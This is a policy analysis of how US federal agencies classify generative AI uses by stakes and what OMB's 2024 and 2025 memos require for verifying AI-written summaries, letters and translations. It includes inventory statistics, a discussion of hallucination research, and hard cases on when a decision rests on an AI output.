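# Matching verification requirements to stakes in public-sector generative AI

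## Generative AI in government and what it means to verify an output

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to an instruction. Government agencies use it to summarize medical records, draft letters and reports, translate documents, write software and answer questions from the public. It saves staff time, but it also makes mistakes that read like correct work, and these can lead an agency to deny someone a benefit, a visa or the right treatment.

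Several governments sort their uses of AI by how much harm an error could do, and apply stricter safeguards to those that could do the most. They usually sort individual use cases, each being an agency's use of an AI tool for one purpose. A chatbot that helps staff find the leave policy is one use case, and the same chatbot summarizing patients' charts is another. The sorting determines which safeguards apply to a use, but someone still has to verify the output to find an error such as a wrong date in a letter. Much of what is formally required for high-stakes uses is not verification.

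### How a language model produces text

Text tools of this kind run on a large language model, a program with billions of numerical settings that its developers have tuned on an enormous body of text. The user types an instruction, called the prompt. The program breaks the prompt into fragments of words, calculates how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Staff can paste a document into the prompt when they want a summary, and some tools first search a database and add the results. The basic process does not compare the finished sentence with a record, but some developers add that step.

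The text can therefore be fluent and wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and year. These were free models from May 2025 with no web search. A current tool that can search would probably find the dissertation, but the reason for the error still applies.

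It is tempting to blame bad training data, or the fragment-by-fragment procedure. Kalai and colleagues blame neither. They compare writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from erroneous ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random plausible errors, and use the language model itself as the sorter: any statement to which it assigns more than a threshold probability counts as valid. A model that sorts badly must also write badly. Roughly,

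rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of missorted statements,

less two corrections, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Spelling follows patterns, so models learn it and rarely misspell. Birthdays follow none, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from its first round of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in that text was true. Government files are full of facts like these: entry dates, case numbers, amounts owed.

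Pasting a source into the prompt helps because the model no longer has to supply the fact, but its answer can still be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the word was in the prompt and has only one D.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but the usual scoring encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning for high scores produces guesses. Human ratings also encourage guessing, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

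*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model, however well it is trained, can be free of hallucinations across all inputs. This is less worrying for an agency with one task, because the proof covers every possible input and gives no error rate for a particular kind, such as clinic notes. The same work also cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so developers can improve accuracy by having a model answer fewer questions. But the theory gives an agency no reason to expect a tool that answers everything and needs no checking.

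A hallucination is content that an output presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source. If a tool summarizes a clinic visit and lists a blood thinner that nobody mentioned, that is a hallucination even if the patient happens to take one, because nothing in the record of the visit supports it. An omission is relevant information in the source that the output leaves out, such as a penicillin allergy that the patient reported. Every sentence in a summary with an omission may be true. Someone who reads only the summary can notice a strange claim, but has no way to tell from it that the allergy is missing.

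### Why a letter is harder to check than a score

Much of the AI that agencies used before chatbots, and still use, consists of classifiers, which return a score or a label. The Social Security Administration, for example, has a model that identifies disability claims that are highly likely to be approved, so that staff can decide them quickly. To test it, an evaluator can take ten thousand old claims, compare the model's picks with the eventual decisions, and report how many picks were wrong and how many easy claims the model missed. Some of the old decisions may have been mistaken, but each claim has one score and one outcome to compare.

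A letter that denies a benefit contains a name, an application date, an amount, a legal rule, a reason and a deadline for appeal. Any of these can be wrong while the rest are right. Even if every detail is correct, the letter can fail by leaving out the option of a hearing. There is also no single correct version to check it against, since many differently worded letters could be acceptable.

Longer documents are more likely to contain an error. Suppose a letter makes 20 factual statements, each with a 99% chance of being right. The chance that the whole letter is right is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82%, so nearly one letter in five contains an error. The 1% error rate is illustrative, since measured rates vary widely with the tool and the task, and fewer letters would be affected if errors tended to occur together. The calculation also gives a misspelled street name the same weight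 as a wrong appeal deadline. Any single accuracy figure for a text generator depends on choices about what counts as one error and how serious it is.

### System tests, output checks and paperwork

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classes "Summarization of Clinical Data" as a high-impact use of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. In the US, this label applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. There are two ways to check whether such a tool is accurate.

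Verification combines system tests and output checks. A system test evaluates a tool on many cases, before or during use, to estimate how often it errs. Testers might run the summarizer on 500 old charts, have clinicians compare each summary with its chart, and count the hallucinations and omissions. An output check examines one output before anyone relies on it, as when the doctor opens the chart and looks for the blood thinner.

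Testing a tool and checking its individual outputs can't replace each other. A doctor who knows that a test found hallucinations in 2% of summaries still can't tell whether a particular summary contains one. Correcting that summary teaches the hospital little about the tool unless someone collects and counts the corrections. Test results also become outdated. Deployed models can change without any update to their documentation, according to research cited in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), and an error rate from the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

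Both come with a good deal of paperwork. In an impact assessment, an agency sets out what a system is for, whom it could harm and how to manage the risk. The assessment may require a system test, and a good one will report the result, but completing it does not involve checking any of the text the system generates. A security authorization is even further from verifying an output. It may apply to a larger computer system, as Das and colleagues observe, in which case it is not evidence that anyone has reviewed the AI part.

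The form that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for federal AI, wrote for US agencies shows how easily system tests and output checks can be confused. For deployed high-impact uses, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has separate questions on pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation. Pre-deployment testing is a system test, monitoring may include one, and training prepares people to check outputs. But no question directly covers whether a person examines each output before it takes effect, and OMB dropped a 2024 question on whether the AI could act without human involvement. The testing question is multiple choice, with no field for an error rate. An agency could give the approved answer to every question and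 still not know how many of its summaries are wrong.

Some answers are less detailed than that. For a résumé-screening tool already in use, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the impact assessment.

### The scale of federal use

US agencies other than the Department of Defense and the intelligence community must list their AI uses every year, and the Office of Management and Budget combines the lists into one inventory. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 use cases. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, and 215 of those are at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

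Of the 3,611 use cases, 1,818 are in deployment or pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally from the same official file, shows only 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilot, with 1,479 not yet deployed and 314 retired. The higher figure seems to include another 338 entries with no clear stage.

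Reported growth rates for the total differ. GovExec and Global Government Forum give 105%, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%. Each calculation is correct, but they start from different 2024 totals because OMB first published that year's inventory before every agency had filed. Agencies' lists were due on December 16, 2024. The first version of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) dates from the next day, and the later version (2025) dates from January 23.

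| Date of the 2024 count | Agencies | Use cases | In the top risk classes of the time | Growth to 3,611 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 | 105% |
| January 23, 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 | 69% |

Four agencies that reported late account for the whole gap of 376 uses: the Department of Justice (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16). All 124 of the additional high-stakes uses came from Justice. The fuller count is the right baseline, so 69% is the better figure.

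Even 69% overstates how much agencies' actual use grew. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from changes in reporting, such as listing research projects that the agency had previously left out. With NASA excluded from both years, growth was about 51%.

These totals combine generative tools with classifiers and other AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted generative uses separately. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports 32 generative use cases at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, while all AI uses at those agencies rose from 571 to 1,110. The generative share therefore rose from about 6% to 25%. Most of the 282 (61%) supported internal work, such as improving written communications and summarizing reports, and another 9% were in health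 and medicine. More than half were still in planning, purchase or development. The count is approximate because GAO's auditors identified generative uses from names and summaries, in inventories with duplicates and empty fields, and then asked the agencies to confirm them. VA, the agency with the most high-stakes uses, did not reply in time.

The available figures for 2025 are shares by topic. Das and colleagues found generative AI in 58.2% of information technology entries and 57.8% of human resources entries. AI Analytics counts 394 technology entries, which would mean roughly 230 generative uses in that field alone, not far below GAO's 2024 total for all fields.

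The individual entries also leave out much of the everyday use. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively if the use is not high-impact, including first drafts of documents, summaries of long reports, meeting transcripts and computer code. In 2025, 86.7% of agencies reported summarizing long reports with commercial AI, up from 39.0% in 2024, though part of that rise probably comes from a new format in which each agency answers once for all its offices. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. The form had no questions about what data went in or who looked at the output. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, so one line on the form can represent thousands of drafts a day.

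An information technology official at the Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews what the AI produces or does, "untenable" due to cuts (Will, 2026). A system test costs money once per version of a tool, but an output check takes staff time for every output. If that time is scarce, someone has to ration it, and the obvious basis is the harm an error could do. The remaining questions are which outputs need which checks, and whether that is decided by the central office that defines the risk classes, the agency that places its own tools in them, or the employee who has a finished draft to check and more waiting.

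## Rights-impacting, safety-impacting and high-impact uses in the United States

OMB, the central office in the US, has defined the top risk class twice. It first did so in March 2024, under President Biden, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced that memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. Both memos apply to AI of every kind, and neither has separate minimum practices for generated text. Anyone asking what an agency must check in an AI-written summary has to infer it from rules that also cover robots and traffic control.

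### The two classes of 2024

In M-24-10, OMB called a use rights-impacting if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance
- equal opportunities, such as fair access to education, housing, credit and jobs
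- access to critical government resources or services, or ability to apply for them.

A use was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure (including voting systems), or strategic assets such as classified information. Neither memo defines "principal basis", though much of the classification depends on it.

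For each class, OMB also listed 14 purposes that it presumed to qualify. Many can involve generated text. Both lists included medical diagnoses and suicide-risk assessments, so most medical AI was in both classes. The rights list also included asylum decisions, eligibility for critical services, recommendations about child custody, and the translation of official messages when the replies are legally binding.

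The presumption applied to any AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, a lower standard than serving as a principal basis for it. An AI summary that an asylum officer reads before deciding a case could easily meet that standard. Only the agency's chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency must name, could decide that a listed use was not in the class. The officer had to base that decision on a documented risk assessment of the particular system in its context and report it to OMB within 30 days.

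Nine minimum practices applied to both classes. Before using a tool, an agency had to complete an impact assessment, test the tool in conditions close to real use, and have someone outside the development team evaluate the evidence. While using it, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, reduce new risks, train the operators, add human oversight for significant decisions, and publish a plain-language description.

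Rights-impacting uses required six more practices. Agencies had to test whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and stop using it for decisions if they couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. They also had to keep monitoring for discrimination and consult the communities affected. They had to notify anyone who received an adverse decision through the AI, and tell them how to contact the agency and about any right to appeal. Where practicable, agencies also had to offer human reconsideration and let people opt out of the AI in favor of a person. The opt-out did not apply to fraud detection, cybersecurity or criminal investigations.

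### The single class of 2025

M-25-21 has one class. OMB calls a use high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

1. a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
3. their access to critical government services or resources
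4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information.

Fifteen categories of use are now presumed to be high-impact. They include patient diagnosis and treatment, benefit applications and fraud detection, risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, hiring and firing, and the identification of criminal suspects. The list still includes translation, both for legally binding responses and for conversations that directly inform an agency's decision.

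OMB included the phrase "principal basis" in the presumption, so on a literal reading the presumption doesn't apply to asylum summaries that an agency considers background. But OMB also requires written documentation when an official decides that a use in a listed category doesn't meet the definition, so the safer reading is that the agency must explain its position either way. The official no longer has to be the chief AI officer, but the chief AI officer must be notified and can reverse the decision.

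The seven minimum practices are pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, remedies or appeals, and feedback from users and the public.

### What OMB kept, dropped and added

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Presumed uses | 14 for each class | 15 |
| Trigger for the presumption | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI output is a principal basis for the decision |
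| Who can take a listed use out of the class | Chief AI officer only | An appropriate official, with written notice to the chief AI officer |
| Minimum practices | 9, plus 6 for rights-impacting AI | 7 |
| Review of tools in use | At least yearly, with a new real-world test | Periodic, where feasible |
| Test for worse performance on some groups | Rights-impacting AI | No separate test |
| Notice to a person after an adverse decision | Rights-impacting AI | None |
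| Opt-out in favor of a human | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | None |
| Appeals and public feedback | Rights-impacting AI | All high-impact AI, where appropriate |
| Exemption for real-world pilots | None | Yes, with conditions |
| Extensions of the deadline | Up to one year | None |
| Grounds for waivers | Two | The same two |
| Deadline for the practices | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

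Some of these changes expand the requirements. In 2024, agencies did not have to offer an appeal to people harmed by a tool that was only safety-impacting, and now they do. The impact assessment must now include a cost analysis and be signed by the official who accepts the risk. The assessment must still cover plans to reduce discrimination, and monitoring must look for violations of civil rights law, but agencies no longer have to compare a tool's performance across groups. A tool that summarizes recorded interviews could be accurate on average but poor with one regional accent, and an agency that computes only the average would not notice.

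Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that the new list omits election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. It also omits emotion detection, student monitoring and recommendations about child custody. Any of these uses can still be high-impact under the general definition, but an agency that decides otherwise doesn't have to put its reasons in writing.

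Agencies had been required to comply or stop using the AI since December 2024, but M-25-21 gave them another 365 days to document that they had implemented the new practices. Brookings gives the deadline as April 15, 2026, but 365 days from the memo's date of April 3, 2025, is April 3, 2026.

### The reasons for the change, and the objections

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), which the trade outlet MeriTalk dates to April 7, describes the change as a move from the previous administration's "risk-averse approach" to a "forward-leaning, pro-innovation and pro-competition mindset". Chief AI officers were to become "change agents and AI advocates", and accountability was to follow the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals". According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Lynne Parker, then principal deputy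 director of the White House science office, said the memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and make agencies more efficient.

The fact sheet gives no example of a use that the 2024 classes wrongly covered, but one is easy to construct. "Performance management" was on the list of rights-impacting uses, and a chatbot that helped a manager write an employee's annual review might well have "significantly influenced" the outcome. The agency would then have had to follow fifteen practices, including consulting affected communities, for a tool that many offices would regard as a writing aid. To avoid this, an agency needed its most senior AI official to sign a separate risk assessment.

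The complaint about breadth continued after the new memo. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, argued in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were reading even the 2025 standard too cautiously, while hiring took 87 days on average. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said agencies too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

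Others worry that the high-impact category is too narrow. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told FedScoop that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without an agency treating it as high-impact. Anex-Ries welcomed OPM's clearer instructions, but objected that AI could summarize and assess job candidates without being subject to the minimum practices.

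The White House called the 2025 policy a fundamental shift, while Brookings concluded that OMB had reinforced the Biden-era structure. Brookings is right about the headings, since nearly every practice in the 2025 memo has a counterpart in the 2024 memo, but the details changed much more. Most of the cuts were to fixed conditions, such as the yearly review, and to measures for telling people that AI had played a part in a decision about them.

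### Pilots, waivers and national security

An agency can run a pilot of a high-impact use without the minimum practices. OMB sets four conditions:

- the pilot is of limited scale and duration
- the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, when possible
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

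An exemption makes some sense because agencies learn the most from trying a tool on real work, and they can't produce real-world results before doing so. M-24-10 exempted controlled tests and encouraged closely monitored pilots as the last stage of testing. The 2025 exemption is looser because OMB doesn't quantify "limited". Doctors may rely on a pilot summarizer's notes to treat real patients, and a wrong dose in those notes is as dangerous as it would be after full deployment.

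A waiver is for a use that the agency accepts is high-impact. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific application if following it would increase overall risks to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". After a hurricane, for example, an agency might waive full testing of a translation tool because survivors would otherwise get no instructions in their language. The officer can't delegate the decision and must base it on a written risk assessment, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver each year. M-24-10 already required public disclosure of waivers, although Brookings describes it as new in 2025.

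If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the practices and has no waiver or exemption, the agency must safely discontinue the AI function. This is the strongest sanction in the memo, but it mostly penalizes skipping a practice, and a tool can still make many errors after an agency has completed all seven. For poor performance, OMB requires a plan to suspend a tool that is not working "at an appropriate level", and the agency decides what that level is. M-24-10 more directly barred agencies from using AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

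Neither memo covers AI that is a component of a national security system, such as a system for intelligence work or military command. This exclusion applies to individual systems rather than whole agencies, so an ordinary administrative tool at the Department of Defense is still subject to the minimum practices. Intelligence agencies are exempt from those practices altogether but are encouraged to follow them.

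In June 2026 President Trump also replaced the separate policy on national security AI, a Biden administration memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and burdened with "ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the old policy came with a framework of concrete steps and prohibited uses, while the new one gives agencies little information on how to protect rights.

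### What the seven practices require of a generated text

VA classes its clinical summaries as high-impact, which makes them a good test of what the memo requires. A summary might list a blood thinner the patient does not take or leave out an allergy, and a hospital would want to know what the memo obliges it to do about that risk.

Pre-deployment testing is the practice most likely to show how often such errors occur. Agencies often can't see a commercial model's code or training data, so OMB lets them query the service and observe the outputs, or send the vendor test data and get the results back. Both methods work for text. But the memo doesn't set a sample size or a pass mark, so reading 20 summaries would count as testing, as would comparing 2,000 summaries with the charts they summarize. The memo also doesn't tell testers to look for omissions.

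The impact assessment has more detailed requirements than any other practice, but few of them concern accuracy. The hospital must support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis, and minutes saved per visit would be enough. It must also summarize the data behind the model and explain why the model suits the task. An error rate would naturally go there, but the memo doesn't require one. An independent reviewer inside the agency then looks for gaps in the assessment, but doesn't have to check any patient charts. The official responsible for the risk can accept it despite the reviewer's comments.

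Monitoring consists of "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible". The review is of the use case, so it doesn't have to include any particular summary. A hospital could have clinicians compare 100 random summaries a month with the charts, or have a manager look at a page of usage statistics twice a year, and call either one periodic human review. The memo is firmer in requiring that monitoring be able to detect changes to the system after deployment, which matters for language models.

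Operators must have training to interpret and act on the output. In M-24-10, OMB specifically required training to combat automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. M-25-21 doesn't mention automation bias. Doctors trained to look for drugs the AI has invented still need time to check the patient's chart.

Human oversight is the only practice that could require someone to check an output before anyone relies on it. The 2025 wording requires oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe when practicable. For a summary, a fail-safe might be a lock that keeps it out of the patient's record until a clinician approves it. "Suitable" could mean that a doctor compares every summary with the chart, or that a supervisor can switch the tool off. M-24-10 was a little more specific, because it required agencies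 to identify the decisions in which the AI could not act without additional human oversight.

Appeals can lead to a check of one output, but only if somebody complains, and usually after the harm has occurred. An applicant can spot a wrong income figure in a letter, but a patient may never see a summary that leaves out their allergy. With no duty to notify people that AI contributed to an adverse decision, some who could appeal won't know to look for an AI error.

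Feedback from users and the public has the same weakness when used to measure accuracy, because it includes only the errors that people notice. A low count can mean that the tool is accurate or that its readers are inattentive. An error-reporting button is still inexpensive and can reveal a pattern, such as a tool that keeps confusing two drugs.

An agency that does all seven can therefore have anything from almost no evidence about its summaries to good evidence, depending on how conscientiously it does them. One other provision of M-25-21 that could help required agencies to write a policy on generative AI by the end of December 2025, with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms". The policy covers low-stakes uses too, and an agency could use it to say when staff must compare a draft with its source, though OMB doesn't require that either.

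### Should OMB set the numbers?

The best argument for leaving the numbers to agencies is that the class covers such different uses. OMB would have to find an error rate that made sense for robot arms, fraud alerts and asylum translations. Even for text alone, a single figure would be arbitrary, because some errors are much more serious than others. Requiring a check of every output would also be impossible for some uses, such as OMB's example of an automated safety mechanism that has to act before a person could approve it. Fixed numbers would also become outdated quickly when models improve every few months. An agency that had to check every sentence from a tool that rarely erred would be taking staff away from work where they could prevent more harm.

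Agencies also have the expertise. A VA clinician knows which omissions are dangerous, and OMB's staff mostly don't.

The first objection to OMB's approach is that it encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a program's results accept the risk of its AI. That official knows the program well but also benefits when the tool goes live on time, and the independent reviewer is a colleague from the same agency. If neither has to state an acceptable error rate before the test, they can decide afterwards that a disappointing result is acceptable.

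Staff shortages make this worse. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture official who called a human in the loop "untenable", was talking mainly about IT and security tools, which he said should run alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, as Will reports. Narrow permissions are a real safeguard for a tool that acts on a network, but they do little for one that writes letters, because a program permitted only to draft denials can still put the wrong appeal deadline in every one. If agencies decide what oversight is suitable while they are short of staff, some will choose only as much as their staff can handle.

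There is also no way to compare how thoroughly agencies test their systems. Two hospitals could use the same summarizer, one after testing it on thousands of charts and the other after trying it for an afternoon, and both could truthfully report that they had tested it.

The argument from variety is convincing against a single federal error rate but much weaker against requiring every agency to set its own. OMB could require each high-impact use to have a written maximum error rate, a sample size and a rule on which outputs a person must check. Agencies would fix these before the test and publish them with the result. VA would and should choose different numbers from the State Department. This would take some time, and agencies would sometimes pick lenient numbers, but outsiders could see them and object.

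### Guidance since April 2025

OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21. In August 2026, OPM still treated it as in force in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, telling agencies that a high-impact use needs either the minimum practices or a waiver request.

The closest thing to an addition is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December 2025. It implements an executive order against "woke AI" and builds on M-25-21 without changing which uses count as high-impact or the practices required for them. It covers every language model an agency buys, whatever the stakes, except in national security systems. New contracts must include two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty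 when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

That addresses hallucination more directly than any of the seven practices, but agencies mostly check vendors' documents. They must ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, user guides and a way to send feedback. They may also ask for accuracy scores and for features that make the model cite its sources. A vendor's score on general questions is weak evidence that a model will summarize veterans' charts accurately. The requirement to give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles may be more useful. Those outputs should include false statements from tools that nobody has classed as high-impact. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

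## When a decision rests on an AI output

The seven minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses, and whether a use is high-impact often depends on whether the AI output is "a principal basis" for the decision. An asylum decision is clearly serious, but it is harder to tell whether it rests on an AI summary, and the agency that wants to use the summary makes that determination.

### The wording of the test

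In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB says that AI can be part of the process in a listed category, such as benefit applications, without being high-impact if its output does not "actually" serve as a principal basis for the decision. In the next sentence of the main text, OMB adds that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". An agency can therefore establish that a use is not high-impact by showing that the decision rests on other things, but not just by pointing out that a person makes it.

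The word "a" also matters, because it allows a decision to have several principal bases. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an analysis of AI at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. That is the natural reading, but it is still vague. If an officer relies on an interview, a paper file, a database check and an AI summary, the memo gives no way to tell whether the summary is a principal basis or a minor aid.

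The vagueness matters more than it did under M-24-10, in which OMB presumed that a listed use was in the class if the AI would at least "significantly influence" the outcome. The 2025 list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision, so an agency now has to determine whether the AI meets that test before it knows whether the presumption applies. The presumption then establishes only that the decision is important, which was already clear for asylum and medical treatment.

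### The argument for the test

The reasoning behind the test seems to be roughly this:

1. The harm an AI output can do comes from the decisions and actions that follow from it.
2. If the output only informs a decision, a person still makes the decision.
3. So an output that only informs needs less checking.

How much testing an AI tool needs depends largely on how its output will be used. In its reply to public comments on its memo *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB said that testing a text summarizer should differ greatly depending on whether it summarizes news articles or reviews veterans' applications for benefits. Even if the software is identical, a missed sentence can harm a veteran far more than someone catching up on the news.

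A decision that rests on an AI output may come long after the output is produced. Suppose an AI tool reads an old medical record and enters "no prior injuries" in a database. Nobody uses the entry to make a decision that day, but four years later an examiner relies on it to deny a disability claim, without knowing that AI wrote it. An agency that looked for a decision when it set up the tool would not have found one.

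The second premise is true of authority but not of information. An examiner can have full power to grant a claim and know nothing about it except what the AI wrote. In another section of M-25-21, OMB explains that AI risks can arise even when the AI "merely informs" a decision, and whether or not the people involved know how much it influenced them. That section doesn't change the definition of the class, so OMB's test can leave out a risk that OMB acknowledges.

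Officials have long relied on summaries written by other people. Judges, for example, read memos from their clerks and are still regarded as the ones who decide the case. But judges choose their clerks carefully and can question them about a memo they doubt. An agency that wants to treat an AI summary like a clerk's memo therefore has good reason to test how reliable it is, though OMB does not require that test for uses outside the high-impact class.

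The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the person deciding will catch the serious errors. Suppose a person makes the final decision in each of two offices, and each office receives 1,000 summaries with 50 serious errors. In the first, reviewers catch 80% of the errors and miss 10. In the second, reviewers read only the summaries. They might notice a few strange claims but almost none of the omissions, so most of the 50 errors would remain.

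Often an output is not a principal basis for a decision only because a person checks it. But if the agency takes the use out of the class for that reason, OMB no longer requires it to train the people who do the checking or to monitor the tool. If the checks then lapse when the office gets busy, the output becomes a principal basis after all. In 2024, chief AI officers had to reassess such a determination if the conditions of use changed significantly. Now they may reassess it at any time but don't have to.

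A decision rests on an AI output unless the person deciding would probably discover an error in the output before acting. This is true however much authority the person has. When they would probably discover the error, the output needs less checking beforehand.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a benefits examiner receives a 300-page file and a two-page AI summary, and has time to read only the summary. The decision then rests on the summary, even if the examiner was free to open the file, because a file that nobody opened can't have been a basis for the decision. If the summary left out a specialist's report that supported the claim, the examiner would have no reason to look for it. For a colleague who reads the whole file and uses the same summary only to find pages, the summary is a minor aid. How the summary should be classified therefore depends on examiners' reading habits, which change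 with the workload. An agency that wants to call its summaries background material should at least know how often its examiners open the file.

An examiner might read the file, deny the claim, have an AI tool draft the denial letter and sign it unread. The letter can't be a basis for the denial, which came first, but OMB's definition also covers actions, and sending a denial letter is an action with legal effect. If the letter gives 30 days to appeal when the law allows 60, the applicant may give up on day 31. That deadline rests entirely on the AI output, so this use should be high-impact. An agency could easily miss this, because first drafts are among the everyday uses that it may report collectively. If the examiner checked the reason, the amount and the deadline against the file and the law, the letter would rest on those sources instead.

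Translated testimony is difficult for a different reason. An officer who interviews an asylum seeker through an AI translator asks follow-up questions and judges whether the account is credible. The translation isn't a reason for the decision in the way that a threat or an arrest is. But if the translator renders "they threatened my brother" as "my brother threatened them", an officer who doesn't speak the language can't tell. Every fact from the interview depends on the output, so the output seems to be a principal basis for the decision.

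OMB's lists support this reading, and the 2025 version is in one respect stricter. M-24-10 left live interpretation off the list if a competent human interpreter was present, while M-25-21 has no such exception for interactions that directly inform a decision. Agencies have still classified translation in different ways:

- In 2024, DHS decided that a real-time translation tool for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was not rights-impacting. According to Just Security, this seemed to be partly because staff would not use it alone for materials vital to a person's rights or benefits.
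- In July 2026, DHS listed what appears to be the same tool as high-impact and deployed, with a start date of June 2025, as reported in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).
- The Department of Labor lists a planned tool for translating documents and communications as not high-impact.

Labor could be right if the tool only translates general information, but not if staff use it to read a worker's complaint.

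The hardest of the four cases is a search tool that misses the decisive document. An officer asks it for evidence of an injury in a 4,000-page file. It returns ten real, accurate passages, and the officer reads them all, but they don't include the hospital record that would have won the case. A better search would have changed the decision, although it is odd to call a missing document a "basis" for it. Checking the ten results would not reveal the problem. The agency would need to test the system on files in which staff already know where the important documents are.

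DHS has treated a tool's search function as a reason to remove it from the class. In July 2026 it removed the Consular Consolidated Database, explaining that the tool was an advanced search function for visa applicants' data and not a principal basis for any decision, according to FedScoop. The tool uses facial recognition to help officers detect fraud and doesn't generate text, but an agency could give the same explanation for a generative search tool. That explanation doesn't cover what happens when the search fails.

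### VA inspectors and Copilot

The VA Office of Inspector General, which inspects and audits the department, had to apply the test to its own use of AI. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) criticizes the department for giving clinicians chat tools without the safeguards for high-impact AI. The inspectors used one of the same tools, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, to review their evidence, which included interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses.

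The report's writers disclosed in an appendix that they had used AI. They used standardized, peer-reviewed prompts, then compared the output with the source material and edited the report, for which they took full responsibility. They cited original sources rather than AI text. They concluded that the use was not high-impact because their teams do not use AI as "the principal basis" for decisions or actions.

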